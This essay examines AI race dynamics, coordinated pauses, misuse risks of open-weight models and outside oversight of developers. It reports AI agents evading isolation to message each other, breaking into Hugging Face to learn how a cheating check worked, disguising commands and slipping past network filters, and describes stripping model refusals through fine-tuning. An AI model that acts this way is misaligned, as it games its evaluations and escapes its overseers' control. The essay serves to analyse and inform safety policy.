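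Partial openness can therefore be worse than either full openness or full secrecy. It shortens the leader's lead, as Bostrom feared, without removing the reward for getting ahead. The clearest example is a single laboratory that publishes while its rivals keep their secrets. That laboratory loses time it could have spent on safety, while its rivals remain as eager to win as before.

Gan calculates that one company can achieve little by restraining itself alone. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

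### Closed leaders and open followers

In 2026, the strongest models are closed, and open developers are roughly four months behind on broad tests. If two closed developers are level and one open developer trails both by four months, then with Gan's numbers, each closed developer has a 36.5% chance of winning the prize, and the open one has a 27% chance.

The open follower adds little to the pressure on the two closed leaders, most of which comes from each other. Finishing a month sooner improves a closed developer's odds by an amount worth about 2.5% of its stake, the same as when all three developers are level. If the open developer dropped out, the improvement would be worth 2.25%. Persuading open developers to close their models would therefore do little to reduce the pressure between the closed ones.

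The open developer matters more when a leader wants to pause. If one closed developer pauses for six months to build safety controls while the others carry on, it ends up two months behind the open developer and six behind its closed rival, and its chance of winning falls from 36.5% to 27%. If both closed developers pause for six months, each has a 32% chance. Agreeing to pause together roughly halves the loss, but the open developer still overtakes them. If they paused for only four months, the open developer would just draw level. The open-weight lag is therefore a rough limit on how long closed developers can pause together and keep their lead.

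This calculation assumes that the follower keeps its pace while the leaders pause. It might slow down, because some developers improve their models by distilling those of the leaders, and they would have nothing new to copy during a pause. On the other hand, if the follower publishes its weights and methods, anyone can continue its work. The leaders couldn't negotiate a pause with everyone who had downloaded the model, as they could with a single closed follower.

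The follower's openness doesn't produce Gan's good result either. The leaders can use everything the follower publishes and still keep their own findings secret. The race at the frontier could disappear only if the leaders published too.

### Rivals that can watch each other

Developers may be willing to slow down without a lead if they expect their rivals to slow down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, g, on a scale where the fastest a company can develop AI is 1. If the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

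Each company's progress increases its own profits at rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both develop at the speed of safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) without any risk. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard of disaster, λ. In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, both do better by keeping pace with safety when:

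λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

But suppose one company is sure that its rival will race regardless. If the company slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. It will race too unless λ is greater than (1 − g)α. This threshold is higher because the company would also lose its lead by slowing down.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies race. Above 1, both racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by changing its own plan. Between the two, the same companies facing the same danger might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is equivalent to 0.9. A company with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its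 rival catches up and then has to race. Slowing down is more profitable only if the rival will respond by slowing down as well.

This weakens Bostrom's claim that a developer in a close race can't pause. When the developers in this model hold back, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as they safely can. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower not to take advantage. That expectation is hard to sustain, especially among more than two developers.

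Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for companies to keep to a safe pace. A company whose new models stay hidden for some months before release can race during that time without its rival knowing. If safety improves half as fast as capabilities can, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if the hidden period is short enough. Independent evaluators inside a company could shorten that period by reporting on its unreleased models.

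Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but in this later model it makes restraint easier. In their model, a team learns how close its rivals are and then makes its only choice, so a close rival gives it a reason to cut safety. In the later model, a company can keep watching its rival and stop holding back if the rival speeds up. Each company knows the other would notice cheating, so it has less to gain by it. Real developers also make repeated choices, so the later model describes them better in this respect, though its two companies have a much simpler task than a whole industry would.

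Sharing safety research would also help, because safety knowledge would improve faster and companies could hold back under a wider range of conditions. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can. Openness about safety and about what a developer's newest systems can do therefore best supports a pause. A company can be open about both without giving rivals its weights or training methods, which would shorten its lead.

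Openness about methods may add another danger if it brings in more developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources over more companies leads the industry to devote more of them to speed, which increases the risk of disaster when AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, presumably because each thinks that if someone is going to build it anyway, it is better to be first.

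Gan's version supports a similar warning. When two laboratories are racing, they accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5%. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three laboratories and 10.6% with four. Gan assumes here that each laboratory's share of the total danger shrinks as more join. If each new laboratory instead adds as much danger as the existing ones, individual laboratories may do less research as more join, though the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

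Open publication is unlikely to have this effect at the frontier, because training the largest models takes more chips than most new developers can afford. It could if training became much cheaper. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several remedies, including mergers, rules about resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer. Each helps only in some conditions. A public developer, for example, would not help if it also rushed to compete.

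### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them had signed by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics again warned of regulatory capture.

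Amodei proposed evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. This is the step a company can take without falling behind. It is also useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it makes hidden progress easier to detect.

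On September 29, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from getting ahead.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier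 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

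The stated reasons for these pauses were incidents and test results, not rivals' actions. OpenAI also did not wait for its rivals to stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. So a leading developer can pause in a close race, at least for a while and after an embarrassing failure.

Rivals' positions are among the reasons developers give for not pausing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This policy reflects Bostrom's argument, since Anthropic would have less room to pause if openness shortened its lead.

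The summer pauses also did less harm to developers' competitive positions than the pause Bostrom had in mind would. In Gan's contest, a two-week delay lowers a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 3%, while a six-month delay lowers them by 36%. The summer pauses show that developers will stop for a few weeks to repair a known fault, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for half a year, with competitors close behind, to look for undiscovered faults.

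## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

A pause gives a developer time to repair a fault, but the repair reaches every user only if the developer still controls the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model that August. People were soon downloading it over three million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

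### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users or ban those who misuse the model, and it also can't reliably label what the model produces. A company that hosts an image model can put a hidden mark in every picture, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the model themselves can leave the mark out.

A developer can take down its download page for a model, which makes the model harder to find, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but this helps only the people who install it. If many products use the same model, they all share its faults, and each product keeps them until its maker updates the product.

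Users can remove safeguards too. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model can leave them off. Others are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo this, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. One skilled person can alter a model and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

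Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

The best-documented harm is synthetic images of child sexual abuse. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. People have also published thousands of text models altered to stop refusing requests, as well as some trained specifically for malicious tasks. Nobody can monitor how people use copies of these models, so a low number of reported attacks is weak evidence that few occur.

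### The marginal-risk test

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, releasing it adds little risk, however alarming the instructions are. Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for this approach. The test has six steps:

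1. Name the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Find out how much of this harm people could cause without the release.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Estimate how much the release adds, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State how uncertain the estimate is and what it assumes.

In the case of Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July 2026, the threat is a criminal who has gained access to a small company's network and wants an AI agent to take over the rest of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on a simulated network of about 20 computers called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

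A criminal with the right skills could already carry out such an attack by hand. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. But the institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards off, so criminals would have a harder time with the public versions. The best open model before K3, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 on average.

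As for existing defences, a real company may have staff who watch for intruders and software that raises an alarm. The simulation had neither.

K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, a criminal who attacked ten such networks would have a 65% chance of taking over at least one.

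K3 was much less useful against well-maintained software. The institutes asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, whereas the best closed models gained it for 20 of the flaws on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified solutions on the company's hardest set of problems.

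Defenders can run K3 against their own networks and fix the weaknesses it finds. A bank probably has people who can do this, but a small company may not. The added risk from K3 therefore falls mainly on small, poorly defended organisations. This estimate assumes that their networks are as easy to attack as the simulation, whose designers built a route through it.

### A biological case

OpenAI did a similar analysis before it released gpt-oss-120b. In biology, the threat it considered was a beginner trying to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it would give such a person meaningful help beyond what they could get elsewhere.

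Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version further in biology, with access to the web, and another in hacking.

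To measure existing risk, they compared these versions with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

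Before the extra training, gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, and on most of the biology tests at least one of them already scored about as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered versions did not reach High.

Existing defences include screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. A beginner also needs practical laboratory skills that a chatbot may not be able to teach. The added risk was therefore probably small in 2025. But defenders can't respond to a new pathogen as quickly as they can to a software flaw, so even a small added risk deserves more weight in biology than in software security.

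The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. The researchers may also have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because they used fairly simple tools and little specialist data. Most of the biology tests consist of harmless questions about skills that an attacker would need, so high scores do not show that a beginner could complete the work in a laboratory.

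The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, K3 completed the British institution's simulated network by itself. The two institutions' simulations differ, but the results show how quickly a judgement about marginal risk can become outdated.

The result also depends on which existing tools the new model is compared with. An open model adds little danger if criminals can easily get around the safeguards on an equally capable closed model, but it adds a lot if those safeguards work. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering the total danger, since small increases add up.

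### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If users can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer might do better not to teach it dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training data for terms linked to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A less strict filter used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless.

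The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge did not suffer. More importantly for open weights, they withstood up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens) of further training on the missing subjects, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

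One such attack uses less than one-thousandth as many tokens as the 550 billion used to train each model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack would cost about $50 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in training models.

Maiwald and colleagues then tried filtering on a different kind of model, one that learns patterns in proteins. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving virus proteins out of the data for some of them. Filtering hurt performance on viruses more in the larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

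Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which might deter a curious beginner but not a well-funded group.

A newer method makes the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at the unwanted subject. For a model with a billion weights, regaining ordinary medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attack would cost $1,000 or more instead of $50. Developers would still need evidence that the method works on much larger models and on dangerous subjects.

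Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody includes with a question. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous subjects, helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied information. They note that someone who can already find the right documents gains less from the model.

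Filtering can also fail for reasons that are hard to predict. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. A filter that works would also remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. A developer that wants to publish weights could do the same and release only the filtered version's weights.

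### Whether four to seven months is enough

Even if open models eventually acquire a dangerous ability, defenders may be able to use closed models to prepare first. How long they have depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in that ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated this lag for cyberattacks.

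The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from some a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

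These estimates are for matching models released up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability the institute had seen, and it cautions that open models may take longer to match them. K3 was still well behind the best closed models in July. The institute did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

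Clark takes the narrowing lag as a sign that the balance between attack and defence is about to change. Whether defenders have enough time depends on how quickly they can find and fix flaws. Suppose they wait one month for access to a new closed model, spend one month finding flaws and one month writing fixes, and need three months to get everyone to install them. They would finish a month early if the lag were seven months but two months late if it were four.

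Installing updates probably takes longest. A browser can update itself within days, whereas a hospital may keep using old equipment that nobody can easily update. Four to seven months would be enough only if the organisations that run such equipment hear about the danger early and have the staff to deal with it. Giving a new model only to large technology companies would help with software they maintain, but it would do less for everybody else.

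The lag must also last as long as defenders expect. It could end early if somebody stole a closed model's weights or if an open developer made a sudden advance. Defenders have to repeat the process for each new closed model, because it may find flaws that the previous one missed. If new models arrive every few months, organisations that need six months to install fixes will never catch up.

In biology the lag is much less useful. Four months is enough to warn laboratories and DNA suppliers, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

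### Misuse of closed models and the needs of defenders

Supporters of open weights reply that criminals misuse closed models too. In OpenAI's 2025 study, o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking exercises, even with its normal safeguards on. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes use the developer's fine-tuning service to train a closed model to ignore its safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on closed models.

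These examples show that keeping weights closed doesn't prevent misuse. Because people can already misuse closed models, an open model with the same abilities adds less risk than it otherwise would. However, a developer that discovers an attack through its own service can still respond, as OpenAI did with the government hackers.

The other reply is that defenders need models they can run themselves. Hacking a network and testing it for weaknesses require many of the same actions, so a closed model that refuses to help with hacking may also refuse to help with testing. A company that has just been hacked may also be unwilling to send confidential records to an outside service. Hugging Face, for example, relied on open models during the July attack.

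Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A security team could therefore test its network far more often, though an attacker would save just as much.

Defenders don't necessarily need the newest open model, however. If an older one can find most of a company's security weaknesses, delaying the release of a more dangerous model does that company little harm. The delay does more harm if attackers already have a better model.

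### A procedure for releasing weights

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, published a procedure for deciding when to release the weights of a frontier model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer decides what data to leave out and estimates how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
2. Before release, it tests versions altered to be as harmful as possible, and gives auditors full access to the model.
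3. It compares the model with existing models and tools to find the marginal risk.
4. It considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it could help them do, and how well society could cope.
5. It puts the model in one of three zones, which determines how to release it.
6. After release, it looks for signs of misuse in altered copies that others have published and in reports of incidents.

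| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publishes the weights and documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Limits access, or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones the release |

A model that is acceptable as a closed service can be too dangerous to release for download, so Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open weights. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, including through an API, and planned to publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

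The procedure leaves much to the developer's judgement. It does not set a separate pass mark for each factor in the fourth step, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. A company eager to release a model could therefore choose the green zone where a more cautious one would choose yellow.

They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This could become risky as the frontier advances, because a model a year behind in 2028 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. The red limits are meant to catch such a model, but they work only if the developer tests it thoroughly enough to notice the danger. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only warn people and ask websites to stop distributing the model.

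Several steps also depend on techniques that are not yet reliable. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups: choosing training data, making safeguards harder to remove, testing altered models, releasing models in stages, and tracing copies after release.

Three of the problems concern filtering training data. Researchers do not know which kinds of harm it can prevent. It seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or tendencies such as offensive language, and it may work badly for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is also hard to extend to many languages, or to images and video, and a developer may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run. A model might also infer dangerous facts from documents that each look harmless.

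Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so they aim to make removal difficult enough to deter most people. To judge whether a safeguard achieves this, testers have to try as hard to remove it as a real attacker would. Tse and colleagues warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Copies are also hard to trace. A developer can put a hidden mark in a model's weights, or compare an altered copy with known models to identify its source, but a determined person can defeat both methods. Until tracing improves, researchers will struggle to learn how many people use an altered model and what they do with it, so estimates of marginal risk will still rely mostly on tests.

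## Whether outside access makes AI systems safer

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders can test a closed one only as far as its developer allows. Openness also lets outsiders make a system more capable, so their ability to test it does not prove that openness favours safety. Bostrom therefore began by assuming that outsiders would contribute equally to safety and capability, in which case openness would speed up both.

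He thought outsiders might nevertheless help safety more, because developers get poorer feedback on safety than on performance and so deceive themselves about safety more easily, and because outsiders may care more about the public good. The second reason might work the other way for an exceptionally altruistic developer, because less conscientious outsiders could weaken its focus on safety.

### Research on open models

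A researcher who studies a model through an API sees only its answers. With the weights, the researcher can also record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer. Such work, called interpretability research, aims to explain why a model behaves as it does. Tse and colleagues add that weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model.

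CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* examined papers that used open models. Academics worked on nearly 90% of these papers and company researchers on nearly 50%, so more than a third must have had authors from both groups. These figures cover AI research in general and do not show how much safety research depends on open weights. CSET also notes that some researchers prefer closed models, which are usually more capable and easier to use. An API is often enough to study how a model responds to questions. Researchers have also studied tampering through the fine-tuning services that some developers of closed models offer.

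Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge need more access than that. O'Brien and colleagues, and later Glarou and Jaggi, made unwanted knowledge harder to restore by changing how they trained their models from the start. They had to control the original training as well as the finished weights, so most open-weight releases would not have been enough.

It is hard to tell whether such results hold for frontier closed models, because only the developer can repeat an experiment that changes the weights. The nearest test is gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which mainly develops closed models. Filtering had little effect on it. OpenAI may have removed too little data, or filtering may work less well on stronger models. Casper and colleagues say that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered out or how much computing they used to do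 it.

Open models closer to the frontier reduce this problem. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. But they still can't study behaviour that appears only in unreleased models.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the case for outside scrutiny as an equation:

total oversight = the company's oversight + Ω × the public's oversight

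Ω measures openness from 0 to 1. Suppose 50 people at a company check a model and 500 outsiders could check it too. If Ω is 0.2, opening the model adds as much oversight as hiring 100 more people. The economists also argue that people use open models in more industries, countries and languages, and so discover more of the ways they can fail.

The equation is an assumption about how oversight adds up, and nobody has measured Ω. It also leaves out what happens after somebody finds a fault. A company that runs an open model on its own computers may never report a failure, and then nobody else learns from it. Catalini and colleagues accept that the overall effect on safety depends on whether access helps defenders more than attackers. They expect it to, because most users act in good faith. That argument is weak for biological weapons, because one attacker could do more harm than thousands of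 well-meaning users could prevent.

### Access by invitation

Closed developers offer several substitutes for the weights:

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's own account of a model's abilities, tests and risks | The developer |
| Evaluation under contract | Access to a model, or to the developer's test methods, to answer agreed questions | Often the developer, through a right to approve publication |
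| Embedded evaluators | Time inside the company, with some of its records and staff | The evaluators and the developer, under terms they negotiate |
| Audit | Records that show whether the developer followed a standard | Whoever sets the terms of the audit |

Of the forms of outside access, system cards reach the most people but let them check the least, because the developer chooses the tests and outsiders usually can't repeat them on unreleased versions of a model.

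Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI contracted METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review how OpenAI had tried to fine-tune the model into something dangerous (METR, 2025). OpenAI set narrow limits on which recommendations METR could make. METR made 17, which OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group received before the release. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public statement to OpenAI for approval.

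Readers of that statement can't know what METR would have written without the agreement. This matters less for gpt-oss, because anyone who distrusts the review can download the model and run other tests, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model.

Audits are better suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises than to judging whether those promises are good enough. The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary.

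### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Bostrom's claim that developers get poor feedback about safety. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked the site, most intensely from July 11 to 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

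In this case the outsider noticed because it was the victim. Researchers with a copy of the model might not have predicted the attack, which involved hundreds of agents working together on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

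OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it checked the records of their work for cheating. OpenAI had apparently never switched on that check. News reports commonly said that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. In about 7% of the records, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only in small experiments.

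The investigators could establish these motives because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Users of OpenAI's products don't normally see this text. Even so, the investigators got less access than METR had said such an inquiry needs, according to The Decoder:

| What METR says investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
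|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete records of the incident | Slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

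OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and agreed to seven questions, including one it had asked to add. The terms excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its planned repairs. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and isolated its test systems better. The public therefore has an independent account of the attack but must rely on OpenAI's assurance that the repairs will work.

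OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It let the investigators quote thirty passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private version, and it cut some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Their understanding also depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite them back. The original plan gave them two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company let them return twice and gave them a much larger set, and they revised their report substantially. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed hundreds of others.

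Hugging Face could publish what it knew without OpenAI's permission. Its account, released on July 29, included code and evidence from its servers. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical and noted that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

The inquiry raises a difficulty for Bostrom's claim that outsiders care more about the public good. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They say this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Outsiders may care a great deal about safety and still need a developer's goodwill. Researchers who can download a model need that goodwill less. A law could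 also free investigators from needing it by giving them a right to the evidence, as laws in many countries do for plane crashes.

### What developers disclose

Releasing weights lets other people test a model but does not oblige the developer to publish any tests of its own. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. The paper also finds no public sign that the leading open-weight developers evaluated safety rigorously.

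That was in July 2025, and some developers have since done better. OpenAI published its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous a month later, and in 2026 Thinking Machines and Z.AI had outsiders test their models. Open-weight developers can therefore publish serious safety tests, but these examples are too few to show that most do.

Attempts to measure transparency suggest that whether a developer releases a model's weights is a poor predictor of what else it shares. Several well-known open-weight models failed the Open Source Initiative's trial, and DeepSeek's R1 reached only the lowest tier of the Model Openness Framework. Closed developers usually score badly on such measures because they withhold the weights, yet some publish more about dangerous capabilities than DeepSeek did. A single score can hide this difference. A company choosing a model to run on its own servers may care most about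 the licence and weights, while a regulator may learn more from safety tests and incident reports.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps themselves when the weights are public. The British and American institutes could use Kimi K3's weights to test the model's hacking ability without Moonshot's cooperation, but their tests came too late to influence the decision to release it.

### Flaws that many systems share

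*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists having fewer single points of failure as one benefit of open weights. Customers can move an open model to another host if the first one fails, but switching hosts doesn't help if the model itself is flawed.

Suppose ten companies each sell an AI product, and any model has a 5% chance of containing a certain serious flaw. If each company trains its own model and the chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one product has the flaw, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all use the same open model, there is a 5% chance that all ten products have the flaw and a 95% chance that none does. The average number of flawed products is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, failures are rarer and affect all ten products at once. A shared closed model carries the same risk, though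 its developer can repair every product at once.

Many systems descend from a few open models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* looked at fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with more than five downloads and found that a growing share during 2025 descended from Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google or DeepSeek models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis that traced 63% of new fine-tuned models to Chinese ones.

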